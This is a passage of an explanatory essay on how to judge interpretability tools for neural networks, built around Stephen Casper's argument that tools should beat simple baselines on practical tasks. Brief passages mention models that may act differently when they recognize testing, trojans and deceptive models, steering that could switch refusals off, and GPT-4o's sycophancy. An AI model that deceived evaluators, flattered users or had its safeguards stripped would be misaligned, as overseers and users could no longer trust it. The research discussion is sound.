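# Engineering usefulness as the test of interpretability tools

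## What interpretability tools are and why they are hard to judge

Interpretability is the area of machine-learning research that studies how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does well on examples. An interpretability tool is a method meant to help people, or other programs, understand how such a network gets from an input to an output. Researchers have built these tools for well over a decade to find faults before a system reaches its users, to change a behavior precisely, to extract knowledge from the network that its makers lack, or simply to understand how the network works. Researchers do not agree on how to tell a good tool from a bad one.

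### Why nobody can read a network's behavior off its weights

In the simplest kind of network, each layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and applies a nonlinear function σ (a common choice turns every negative number into zero). The result, σ(Wh + b), is the list passed to the next layer. These intermediate lists are the network's activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. In an image classifier, the input list holds the brightness of the pixels, and the output list holds a score for each possible label.

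Anyone who has a model's file can print every weight and activation, which makes a network far easier to inspect than a brain. But the numbers come with no explanation of what they mean. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A developer picks the architecture, the data and the quantity to optimize. Training then sets the weights through a very long series of small corrections, and nothing records what a given weight is for.

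A single neuron (one entry in a layer's list) tends to respond to several things that look unrelated to a human, a property researchers call polysemanticity. As a result, researchers mostly can't explain a network by listing one meaning for each neuron. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting those directions overlap. This remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

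A network may also solve a problem in a way nothing like a person's. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned clock arithmetic using a Fourier transform, which its researchers worked out only afterwards. It also describes how some image models identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a classifier can score very well on test photos from the same collection, because those show fishermen too, and then fail on a fish photographed swimming. The test score doesn't reveal this reliance on fingers, and the weights encode it in a form that nobody can read.

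### The main families of tools

Suppose an engineer has such a fish classifier and does not yet know about the fingers.

A saliency method marks which parts of an input influenced the output. A common version computes, for every pixel, how much the "fish" score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and displays the results as a heat map over the photo. Ideally, the map highlights the fingers. But each map covers only one photo, and it shows which parts of the photo mattered without showing what the network did with them.

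Feature synthesis means generating an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron or output, so that people can see what the network responds to. The program starts from an image, often plain noise, and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the "fish" score, under constraints that keep the image from turning into static. If pink, jointed shapes appear among the scales, the engineer has a reason to check whether the network is using hands to recognize fish, even if nobody suspected that beforehand.

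A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property of the input or of the model's state. The engineer has to suspect beforehand that the property, such as the presence of hands, is represented. They collect photos with and without hands, record the activations h at some layer, and fit a formula Wh + b that predicts "hand" or "no hand". If the probe works on new photos, the layer carries information about hands, but the network may not use it, because later layers may ignore it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorizing. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

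A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active units from a large set. They hope that each unit stands for one concept. In symbols, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a fixed direction, each α gives the strength of one unit, and nearly all the α's are zero for any particular photo. The engineer then tries to name each unit by looking at the photos that activate it most. One of the units may respond to fingers, but Sharkey and colleagues report that, more often than not, no small set of units matches the concept a practical task needs.

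Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a chosen direction to its activations. An engineer who has found a "finger" direction φ with a probe or an SAE can replace h with h − cφ for some number c and run the classifier again. If the "fish" score then drops sharply on the fishermen's photos while the scores for other labels stay about the same, that is decent evidence that fingers were raising the "fish" score. So steering can test an explanation as well as change a behavior. Most current work on steering is on language models, where the direction might represent refusing a request or flattering the user.

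Circuit analysis traces a computation through the network's parts. Researchers choose a task and a set of inputs for it, and treat the network as a graph of connected components. They then swap one component's activation for the value it would have had on a different input. If the output changes, the component matters for the task. The circuit consists of the components that matter and the connections between them. The next, slower step is to guess what each piece does and devise an experiment that could prove the guess wrong. For the fish classifier, the finished explanation might be that edge detectors feed a finger detector, which feeds the "fish" score.

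Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations. Circuit analysis is the clearest example, but people use the term "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic only if someone has then intervened on the direction it found.

### Black-box and white-box methods

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method reads or changes the model's internals. Probes, SAEs, steering and circuit analysis are white-box. So are the versions of saliency maps and feature synthesis described above, because they need gradients, which a program computes by working backwards through the weights. The distinction is about access to the model, and interpretability tools can be of either kind. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives LIME and SHAP,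 two popular techniques for estimating which parts of an input mattered, as examples of black-box explanation.

The engineer with the fish classifier also has black-box options, and some take very little effort, such as cropping the hands out of fifty photos and seeing whether the scores drop. Anyone who claims that a white-box tool is worth the effort has to compare it with simple tests like this one.

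Still, there are reasons to look beyond inputs and outputs. Two networks can give the same answers on every test even though one uses a robust rule and the other uses a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Barez and colleagues also worry that capable language models may recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. No finite list of inputs can rule that out. However, white-box work requires the weights, which outsiders often cannot get, and it takes more computing and more of the researchers' time.

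### The missing answer key

A classifier is easy to grade because somebody has labeled the test photos, but an explanation of a classifier is hard to grade because, for most networks, nobody knows the true explanation, which researchers call the ground truth.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the world from the features that influenced the model's prediction. Fins and scales are among the features that make something a fish, but this classifier relies on fingers. Most people would find a saliency map that highlighted the fins sensible, even though it would be wrong about the model, and a correct map highlighting the fingers would look to them like a malfunction. Human judgment of whether an explanation seems right is therefore weakest when a model relies on features people don't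 expect, which is also when they most need an explanation.

It is also unclear whether one correct explanation always exists. The same circuit can be described by where information moves or by the algebra of its weight tables, and the choice depends partly on what the researcher cares about. Even careful explanations in a clean mathematical setting have been revised. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations (abstract relatives of addition). Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader framework that covers them. These networks were tiny, and mathematicians completely understand the problem they were trained on, so it is hard to be confident about explanations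 of large networks.

One solution is to test tools on networks built to have a known mechanism. Researchers can write a network's weights by hand, compile a simple program into weights that carry it out exactly, or train a network in a way that forces a chosen causal structure on it. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark, uses models whose behavior follows a known decision tree, so the right answer is available for comparison. But networks with known mechanisms are mostly small or artificial, and a tool that works on them may not work on the systems people worry about. Another approach is to treat published explanations of real networks as the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do interpretability research automatically, warns that these explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and that an agent may have memorized them.

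### Four standards in use

Without an answer key, researchers fall back on indirect standards. Four are common.

The weakest evidence for an explanation is that it looks convincing. A researcher shows the photos that most activate a neuron, and readers see fingers in all of them and accept the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues list reasons to distrust this kind of evidence. People can find a plausible theme in the top examples for a random direction in a model's activation space. In one study of the language model BERT, annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some saliency methods produce maps that do not depend on the model.

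A better standard is whether the explanation predicts behavior. If the classifier really relies on fingers, a photo of a hand holding a sandwich should get a high "fish" score and a trout alone in a stream a low one. Either prediction could turn out wrong, so the explanation can be tested. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One measure of prediction is how much more often people guess a model's output correctly with the explanation than without it. *Pando* uses a stricter comparison, scoring white-box tools by how much they improve predictions on unseen inputs over black-box methods. Otherwise, a tool could get credit for information that simply questioning the model would have revealed.

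SAEs have introduced a more technical standard, which is how well the explanation reconstructs the activations. If ĥ is the SAE's version of the activations h, and h̄ is their average, the unexplained share is the mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² divided by the mean of ‖h − h̄‖². Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Researchers also put ĥ back into the network in place of h and measure how much worse the network performs. When one team did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million units, the resulting model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Better reconstruction is desirable, but it doesn't guarantee a true explanation, because an SAE can reproduce the activations in a different way from how the network produces them, and a unit that people can easily name may have no effect on what the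 network does next.

Finally, one can ask whether the tool helps with a task, such as finding a trojan (a fault deliberately planted in a model that makes it misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input), discovering a failure that nobody planted, or changing one behavior without spoiling others. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish being useful from the higher bar of being competitive, which means doing at least as well as the baselines with comparable resources and access. A baseline is the best ordinary method for the same task. For the fish classifier, it could be having a colleague scroll through the misclassified photos for an hour. If the colleague notices the fingers before the engineer with the SAE does, the SAE is not competitive.

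This standard is attractive because it mostly avoids the need for a known correct explanation to check a tool's output against. Whoever planted a trojan knows its trigger and can check whether a tool finds it, and a repair can be tested on new inputs. But success on a task does not show that the explanation behind it was true, and a true explanation may have no use yet.

Most people in the field would agree that usefulness matters, but they disagree about how much weight it deserves next to other standards. The strong position is the usefulness test, which judges an interpretability tool by whether it helps with a practical task more than the available alternatives do. Stephen Casper, its fullest advocate, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that applications give clearer signals of progress than exploration does, though he granted that engineers also benefit from basic research. Others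 want a complete causal account of what a network computes, and would put a lot of resources into getting one.

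## The argument that tools should be judged by their usefulness

Casper set out the usefulness test in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), twelve blog posts he wrote as a PhD student at MIT. He works on interpretability himself, and one of the papers he criticizes is his own. His starting point is that researchers have written thousands of papers on interpretability (one database lists 5,199) and that engineers hardly use the resulting tools. He doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it goes roughly like this:

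1. What mainly justifies interpretability research is the help it can give in making AI safe.
2. Making AI safe is an engineering problem.
3. Researchers' intuitions, and weak tests improvised for each paper, do not pick out the tools that help with that problem.
4. A tool deserves no extra credit because its method is interesting or difficult.
5. So interpretability tools should face practical tasks, in competition with every other method for the same task.

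Casper concedes that purely exploratory work is "good and necessary". But he told Filan that most interpretability research in AI safety went into basic understanding, and that he wanted to pull the field back toward the middle. He also wants researchers to label exploratory work as such and to be able to explain how it could lead to something practical. So someone could accept all five steps and still fund plenty of research that produces no competitive tool.

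### Earlier critics

Parts of this argument are older. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that their motives were "diverse and occasionally discordant". He asked anyone offering an after-the-fact explanation of a model to state a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that evaluation mostly came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They thought the most direct test was an experiment with real users doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, with explanations written by people as a baseline. A chapter in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2018) argues that early interpretability work falls short because it ignores utility, and that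 engineers can only optimize what they can measure.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as a fair or reliable system. She wrote that treating interpretability as the problem rules out solutions that don't involve interpreting. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues, including Casper, reviewed over 300 works on the insides of neural networks and called the status quo "largely unproductive". They asked for more work on diagnosing and repairing faults and on benchmarking tools.

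His sequence puts much more weight on comparing tools with competing methods than Lipton did. A tool could meet Lipton's standard by doing what its makers promised, even if a much simpler method did it better. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of the argument, keeps this comparison but broadens what a tool can be useful for.

### Whether safety is the purpose, and whether it is engineering

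Casper argues that interpretability matters for safety because any evaluation short of deploying a system is only a proxy for how it will behave. A test set can miss a bad solution or even reward it. Interpretability tools let people look for flaws without knowing in advance what those flaws are.

But people have other reasons for doing this research. Räuker and colleagues list several, including deciding who is responsible after a failure, forecasting AI progress, and extracting knowledge that a model has learned and its makers lack. Doshi-Velez and Kim list scientific understanding separately from safety. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants the field to diversify away from AI safety, and values what interpretability offers linguistics and cognitive science. For researchers with these aims, Casper's first premise is false.

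This weakens the argument less than it might seem to. The argument works about as well for other practical purposes as it does for safety, and Orgad and colleagues roughly extend it this way by counting better performance as well as better safety. It won't persuade someone who wants only understanding, but the work Casper criticizes most sharply comes from people who say they do it for AI safety.

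A different objection to treating safety as an engineering problem is that engineers need theories. Potts compares an AI field without theories to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. Filan made a related point to Casper, that if researchers could develop a science of deep learning that predicts what a given training method will do on given data, they would have less need to inspect each finished model. Casper replied that he had no argument in principle against this, but that deep learning has mostly advanced by trial and error. He added that people were already promising a basic science of networks around 2017, and that by 2023 he could see no particularly remarkable progress on it.

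Potts has some counterexamples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat the existing ones. Researchers later discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. This discovery led to better designs for state space models, a rival family of networks. These are real successes, but they concern performance, and Potts concedes that he has none for safety. He points to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit behind the sycophancy. Orgad and colleagues, however, cite a possible safety success, Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during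 a safety audit of Claude in 2025.

The wind-shear example shows that a piece of research can serve an engineering goal without being a tool. Usefulness still matters, though. Structural engineers value a model of wind because it predicts the loads on a building, and they would replace it with one that predicted them better. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer a sensible rule that the evaluation should match the claimed contribution. Someone who offers a tool should show that it works on a task, while someone who offers a theory should provide a different kind of evidence.

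### The dog neuron

Casper explains his objection to intuition with an example about a single neuron in an image classifier. A researcher runs feature synthesis on the neuron, sees dogs in the resulting picture, and says that the tool has found a dog neuron. Casper thinks this is a reasonable hypothesis, but objects that the researcher presents it as a conclusion.

Next, the researcher passes some photos through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to anything else. This is a test, since the prediction could have failed, but Casper still considers it too weak because a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something much more complicated.

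Finally, the researcher removes the neuron and runs the network again. The network can no longer classify dogs correctly, but it does as well as before on everything else. The same happens with pictures of dogs unlike any in the training data. At this point Casper is satisfied, because the researcher has used the interpretation to control what the network does.

Räuker and colleagues had used a simpler version of the example. They liked removal tests because these show what a neuron causes rather than what it correlates with. They also warned that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on the context and on which other neurons are disturbed at the same time. If the network had a spare dog neuron, removing the first might change nothing, and the researcher would reject a correct interpretation.

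The dog neuron doesn't quite meet Casper's own standard. Hardly anyone wants a classifier that can't recognize dogs, so the edit demonstrates control but isn't of much use. It also wasn't compared with any other method. Briefly retraining the network to ignore dogs might have had the same effect with less work. To pass the usefulness test, the researcher would need an edit that somebody wants and evidence that using the neuron was a better way to get it than retraining.

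### What weak evaluation selects for

Casper worries about where a whole field will end up if it evaluates tools by intuition. If researchers reward explanations that people find satisfying, they will get tools that explain simple mechanisms, because people grasp those easily. If researchers also choose which examples to show, they will get tools that do well in the best case, but safety depends more on the average and worst cases.

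A quantitative score doesn't necessarily show that a tool is useful. Researchers may score a tool on the same quantity it was trained to optimize or, because the field has no standard measure, choose one that makes the tool look good. Casper admits that he and his coauthors did something similar when they tested ways of grouping neurons into clusters using only proxy measures, without connecting the clusters to a practical task.

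However, many tests fall between a researcher's hunch and a practical task. One reader of the sequence brought up causal scrubbing, a Redwood Research method that replaces the activations an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Casper agreed that this was a highly valuable way to measure how well a hypothesis explains a network, though he warned of pitfalls. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest cheap experiments, such as having ordinary people guess a model's output from an explanation or say what would change that output. For methods that are still immature, they allow tests without people, as long as there is reason to trust the proxy.

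Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a way to find out whether the tools that win these simpler tests also do well at practical tasks. They start with a table M that has a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. Matrix factorization, a standard technique, approximates the table by giving every task i a short list of numbers uᵢ and every method j another list vⱼ, chosen so that Mᵢⱼ ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ. The numbers might correspond to things that a simple experiment can measure, such as how much time the user has or whether they need to understand one decision or the whole model. If so, researchers could predict how a method would do on a new task without running the full study. But they would first have to fill in a good part of the table, which Doshi-Velez and Kim admit is expensive because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

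So Casper's case against relying on intuition alone is well supported. His case against the better easy-to-run tests is weaker, because it depends on how well they predict practical performance, which his argument doesn't settle.

### Four papers from one conference

Casper wanted to show that poor evaluation was common without choosing papers he disliked. He selected all four papers with "interpretability" in their titles that were accepted in 2021 at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference.

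Kong and Chaudhuri studied how much individual training examples influence a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate its inputs. They confirmed that examples strongly influenced themselves, which Casper considers trivial, and that the influential examples looked similar to the input in question, which he considers a matter of intuition. They also found that the method flagged unusual inputs as anomalies slightly more often than ordinary ones.

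Arenas and colleagues designed a logical language for stating properties of models, and in their only experiments they timed it on decision trees. Casper grants that they aimed to develop theory rather than a tool.

Pan and colleagues trained an image model to skip the uninformative patches of a picture, which made the model faster. They then displayed the remaining patches as a saliency map and called it obviously better than the maps from other methods, but Casper looked at the same pictures and didn't find this obvious.

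Ismail and colleagues trained networks to have cleaner saliency maps and measured how well the maps covered the features needed for classification. They compared their method with a random baseline but not with any earlier method. Previous research had linked this kind of training to networks that are harder to fool, but Ismail and colleagues did not test for that practical benefit.

Casper's verdict was that none of the four had connected its method to anything of practical value.

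If a share p of all interpretability papers make this connection, the chance of drawing four in a row that don't is (1 − p)⁴. If p were one half, that chance would be about 6%, so finding none in four papers is decent evidence against the view that most of the field evaluates its tools well. If p were one fifth, it would be about 41%, so the check can't distinguish a field in which one paper in five does this properly from a field in which none do.

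This calculation is also too generous, because it treats the four papers as random draws. Someone who had built a good debugging tool might well put "debugging" in the title and leave out "interpretability". Casper was the only grader, and he already had a view. His treatment of Pan and colleagues seems particularly debatable. A faster network is useful in practice, and he said the speedup was nice, but he marked the paper down for containing little about interpretability. That's a strange reason from someone who argues elsewhere in the sequence that the word "interpretability" has no fundamental importance to an engineer. In the check's favor, its selection rule left him no room to pick his targets within the list.

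Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. That figure is hard to interpret, since the authors had chosen a workshop with that theme and reviewers may differ in strictness. A 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues is more informative because it looked at how other researchers used interpretability papers. Those researchers cited the papers mostly for their concepts, and most citations did not credit the papers with a change in how anyone trained, designed or evaluated a model.

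### The parable of the biased classifier

In 2015, users found that a Google image classifier had labeled many photos of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix the problem.

Alice is extremely skilled at mechanistic interpretability. After a great deal of work, she identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, develops a detailed hypothesis about them, and publishes it with five types of evidence. Another researcher later edits the model as her hypothesis suggests. The hypothesis turns out to be imperfect, and the model now classifies many gorillas as humans.

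Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training data, notices that it contains very few Black people, and suggests adding more and retraining. This mostly fixes the problem, with no side effects.

Casper argues that interpretability tools are interchangeable with anything else that helps people evaluate or repair a model, including looking through the dataset. Comparing Alice's explanation only with other mechanistic explanations would be grading on a curve. Orgad and colleagues use the same phrase for comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They define usefulness as the advantage a method gives over simpler ones that require no deep understanding of the model. For instance, steering with an SAE would be useful if it improved a model's refusals more than a well-chosen prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behavior)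 did.

Casper's parable can't show how often an approach like Bob's would work better than one like Alice's, because Casper decided how both repairs turned out. The shortage of Black people in the data was real, according to Krishnan. One reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the classifier from labeling anything as a gorilla. This is simpler than either repair in the story, but it leaves the underlying fault in place, which might matter a lot in a system with higher stakes. Casper himself says that Alice's work might still lead to useful insights later.

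Another reader defended grading on a curve with the example of electric cars. Early ones were promising but worse than gasoline cars in almost every other respect, and people who judged them leniently turned out to be right. Whether a method's current performance predicts its later value is partly a question about the history of research. But the example conflates deciding which technologies to develop with choosing one to use now. An investor making the first decision has reason to make allowances for a young technology. A driver who has to cross a desert tomorrow doesn't, and neither does an engineer choosing a tool to check a model before its release.

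A more serious worry is that ordinary methods may stop working in the cases people fear most. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone could audit a model for trojans through black-box testing alone. If so, a white-box tool that performs worse than prompting today could be one of the few that work on a deceptive model. Casper partly agrees, and told Filan that interpretability is one of a small set of approaches that could characterize such hidden problems. But he also points out that AI can do immense harm without deceiving anyone, and that mechanistic interpretability has competitors even here, such as latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations during training and teach it to behave well anyway. So the worry about hidden misbehavior is a reason to compare tools on harder tasks that contain hidden faults, rather than to exempt any tool from comparison.

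### Three kinds of task

Casper proposes three kinds of practical task. A tool can help someone predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. For example, it might lead the engineer with the fish classifier to guess correctly that the network will label a photo of a handshake as a fish. This category includes designing inputs that fool a network and finding trojans, the task in a benchmark Casper built with colleagues. A tool can also guide an edit, such as removing the classifier's reliance on fingers without changing anything else. Or it can let people replace the network with something simpler that does the same job, such as a decision tree or a short program. Casper argues that these cover all the possibilities, since an engineer can work with a system's inputs, work on the system, or get rid of it.

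Understanding can also guide a decision without being a tool for any of these tasks. Orgad and colleagues build on this possibility by calling interpretability work actionable if its insights inform actions toward a goal outside interpretability. They define actions as decisions that people "would not have" made otherwise. They then assess how precisely the work specifies the action and how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. A vague remark that a finding could inform safety research scores low on both. Model editing based on a theory of where a network stores facts scores high, because researchers specified the edits exactly and measured the results.

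Some of the decisions they have in mind fit Casper's scheme. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic model because it relies too heavily on patients' demographic details is acting on a prediction about how the model will treat future patients. Other cases fit less well. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters without having to predict the system's failures, edit it or replace it. Engineers also used the discovery of induction heads to design new networks, so their decisions were about different systems from the one researchers had studied.

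These cases show that Casper's list is incomplete. A comparison is still needed, because a tool deserves no credit for a decision that people would have made anyway, but it is much harder to make in these cases. An experimenter can give one group of engineers an SAE and another a search engine and see which group finds the fault first, but can't rerun the history of state space models without induction heads. Orgad and colleagues also acknowledge that their successful examples make up a relatively small fraction of the literature.

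Potts gets a far more favorable count by including informal analysis. He argues that all major innovations in AI come from extensive study of how networks learn and behave, and he considers such study interpretability even when it is ad hoc and relies heavily on intuition. Under that definition, interpretability could hardly be useless, but the definition doesn't help an engineer decide whether to train an SAE. Casper uses the word at least as broadly, and he gave up looking for a definition. He doesn't need one, because his test compares particular methods on particular tasks and doesn't require judging interpretability as a whole.

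Lipton argued that people want interpretability when a model's formal objective doesn't match what they care about. A company may want its hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but it can't directly optimize ethics or legality, so it asks for an explanation and hopes to notice if something is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly trace the need for interpretability to problems that nobody has managed to specify completely. If they are right, a benchmark task with a clean numerical score may omit what made people want an explanation.

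Planted faults partly avoid this problem, because people using the tools have to search without a specification, as they would in real life. How well the result generalizes to naturally occurring faults depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them.

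## What it takes to beat other methods fairly

Researchers who want their tool to beat the alternatives can usually make it do so, often without realizing, by choosing a task that suits it or a weak alternative. The usefulness test is only as good as the comparison behind it, so "competitive" needs an exact definition.

A tool is competitive on a task if, in a fair comparison, its average score over repeated runs is at least as high as the best baseline's. A comparison is fair if the researchers choose the task before trying the tool, tune the baselines as carefully as the tool, give every method the same access to the model and the data, and hold every method to the same budget, counting the resources each one uses. A tie makes a tool competitive but gives an engineer no reason to switch to it, so to pass the usefulness test the tool has to beat the baselines or add something they lack.

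### The conditions of a fair comparison

The task has to be chosen first because modern tools offer so many chances to find something that works. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. About 65% of the units in the largest SAE never activated in a sample of ten million tokens (pieces of text), which leaves some 12 million that did. Anyone who browses that many units will find a few that do something striking, and can then call that the task. Casper calls this a streetlight demonstration, after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that's where he can see. One remedy is to take the task from someone else's work. Casper suggested that Anthropic try to use an SAE to reproduce a random sample of the edits in an earlier paper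 on model editing.

Weak baselines are harder to spot, because a reader can't see the better method that nobody tried. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used SAE units to remove a gender bias from a classifier, without any labels that separated gender from what the classifier was supposed to predict. Casper thought this was a toy task but admired the work, because engineers often have to debug a model without knowing exactly what they're looking for. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also does well on this task, so the SAE's success is now much weaker evidence that SAEs are needed.

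What counts as equal access depends on whose problem the researchers are trying to solve. Looking through the training data, as Bob could in Casper's parable of the biased classifier, is a fair baseline for Google, but not for an outside auditor who has the weights and no data. A white-box tool that outperforms other methods on an open model doesn't help someone who can only send prompts to a closed one.

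SAEs are hard to compare with other methods on compute because they need most of it before the first task. Suppose, with invented figures, that training an SAE takes 6,000 hours on one processor and each task takes another 2, while fine-tuning takes 14 hours per task and needs no upfront training. Over n tasks, the SAE takes an average of 6,000/n + 2 hours per task, which is less than 14 only when n is above 500. A company that edits its model every day might reach that many tasks, but a researcher who wants to make one edit wouldn't. Casper acknowledged that the upfront compute complicates any comparison, but he didn't accept it as a reason to leave out the baselines.

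Finally, a single run can be misleading, especially if it is the best of many. If someone tries 20 equally good versions of a tool and the scores vary randomly, the best will typically score about 1.9 standard deviations above average. So researchers should choose the version on one set of data and report its score on another. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that they could have wrongly concluded that SAEs beat the baselines if they had trained probes on many SAEs and kept whichever did best on the test data. They also found relatively few earlier studies in which SAEs had helped with a real task, and each of those looked at a single example.

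### Winning alone and adding to a toolbox

An engineer who already has good baselines may care only whether adding a new tool to them improves the results. The tool can do that even if it loses every overall comparison with those baselines.

The following invented figures compare how well a baseline and a new tool detect four properties of a text. The score is the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

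| Task | Baseline | New tool | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.85 |

The tool does worse on three of the four tasks and on average, but an engineer who uses it only for task D raises the average from 0.825 to 0.85.

This assumes that the engineer knows when to use the tool. In practice, they have to choose a method for each task by trying both on a limited set of examples. If those examples lead them to wrongly choose the tool on task A, the average falls back to 0.825, the same as without the tool. If they also choose wrongly on task B, the average drops to 0.80, which is worse than without the tool.

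Kantamneni and colleagues built their study around this choice, using a method they call a "quiver of arrows". They collected 113 yes-or-no detection tasks, such as telling from a language model's activations whether a headline made the front page. Their baselines were five ordinary ways of training a probe, with ten settings for each. For every task, they picked the method that did best on validation data (examples set aside for choosing) and scored it on fresh test data, once with only the baselines to choose from and once with SAE probes added. When training data was plentiful and balanced, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly compared with using the baselines alone.

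The quiver method only works when the validation data resembles the data the probes will later be used on. Kantamneni and colleagues dropped it when they tested probes on mislabeled data and unfamiliar kinds of input, and instead compared one SAE probe directly with one baseline. A team checking a model for deception might have the same problem, since it may have no confirmed examples of deception to use in choosing between methods.

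A new tool can more easily prove useful in searching for faults, because an engineer can keep every real fault that any method finds. Suppose a model has 100 faults (these figures are invented too) and ordinary testing finds 60. One new tool finds 58, but testing had already found 55 of them. Another finds only 40, of which 25 are new. On its own, the first tool nearly matches ordinary testing and the second falls well short, but adding the second to ordinary testing brings the total to 85 faults, while adding the first brings it only to 63. The engineer also has to consider the time each method takes. If the second tool takes a week to run, and another week of ordinary testing would find 30 new faults rather than 25, the engineer should do the testing first.

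So anyone reporting a comparison should publish which cases each method got right, since totals can't show whether the methods succeeded on the same cases. In the fault example, researchers who had only the totals would keep the wrong tool.

### Five tiers of rigor

In October 2024, Casper sorted safety-oriented interpretability research into five tiers:

1. Pontification. Researchers look at some results, propose an interpretation and treat it as established.
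2. Basic science. They use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction comes true.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations. They do a useful type of task, but the task is simplified, hand-picked or chosen to suit the tool.
4. Useful engineering. They show convincingly that the tool does a useful task better than other methods do, or does something that no other method can.
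5. Net safety benefit. They show that the tool is competitive in practice and also reduces risk more than it helps people build more powerful AI.

In the dog-neuron example, trusting the synthesized picture is pontification, checking real photos is basic science, and removing the neuron is a streetlight demonstration.

Casper thought research had barely reached useful engineering, with one study, and that nobody had yet shown a net safety benefit. Unless somebody does, he wrote, mechanistic interpretability will have been a waste for safety purposes. This goes further than his earlier posts, which mostly complained that engineers couldn't use the tools. He wrote that he might have worried too much about the field's failures and thought too little about what would happen if it succeeded.

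Casper worries that engineers can use a good tool for almost anything. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, found that changing a language model's activations gives fairly clean control over whether it refuses requests. A company could use this to make refusals more reliable, and someone else could use it to switch them off. Casper expects mechanistic tools to favor defenders overall, because removing an ability from a model should be easier than adding one. But he doubts that the leading AI companies will use the tools only for good, and thinks outsiders will struggle to monitor what the companies do.

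A tool can be useful without making AI safer, but Casper's top tier requires a different kind of evidence from the tier below it. An experiment can show that a tool finds more trojans than the baselines, but not what happens once thousands of engineers have it, some trying to make their models safer and others trying to make them stronger. A tool might also reduce risk without anyone being able to prove it. The field could therefore do some good without reaching the top tier, which requires a convincing demonstration.

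### Scoring Anthropic's 2024 paper

On May 5, 2024, Casper published ten forecasts about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs, which turned out to be *Scaling Monosemanticity*. He scored the paper when it appeared 16 days later. For each thing he had forecast, he added 1 − p if the paper contained it and subtracted p if it didn't, where p was the probability he had given.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Score |
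|---|---|---|---|
| People inspect the inputs that activate a unit and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Edits that turn hand-picked units up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
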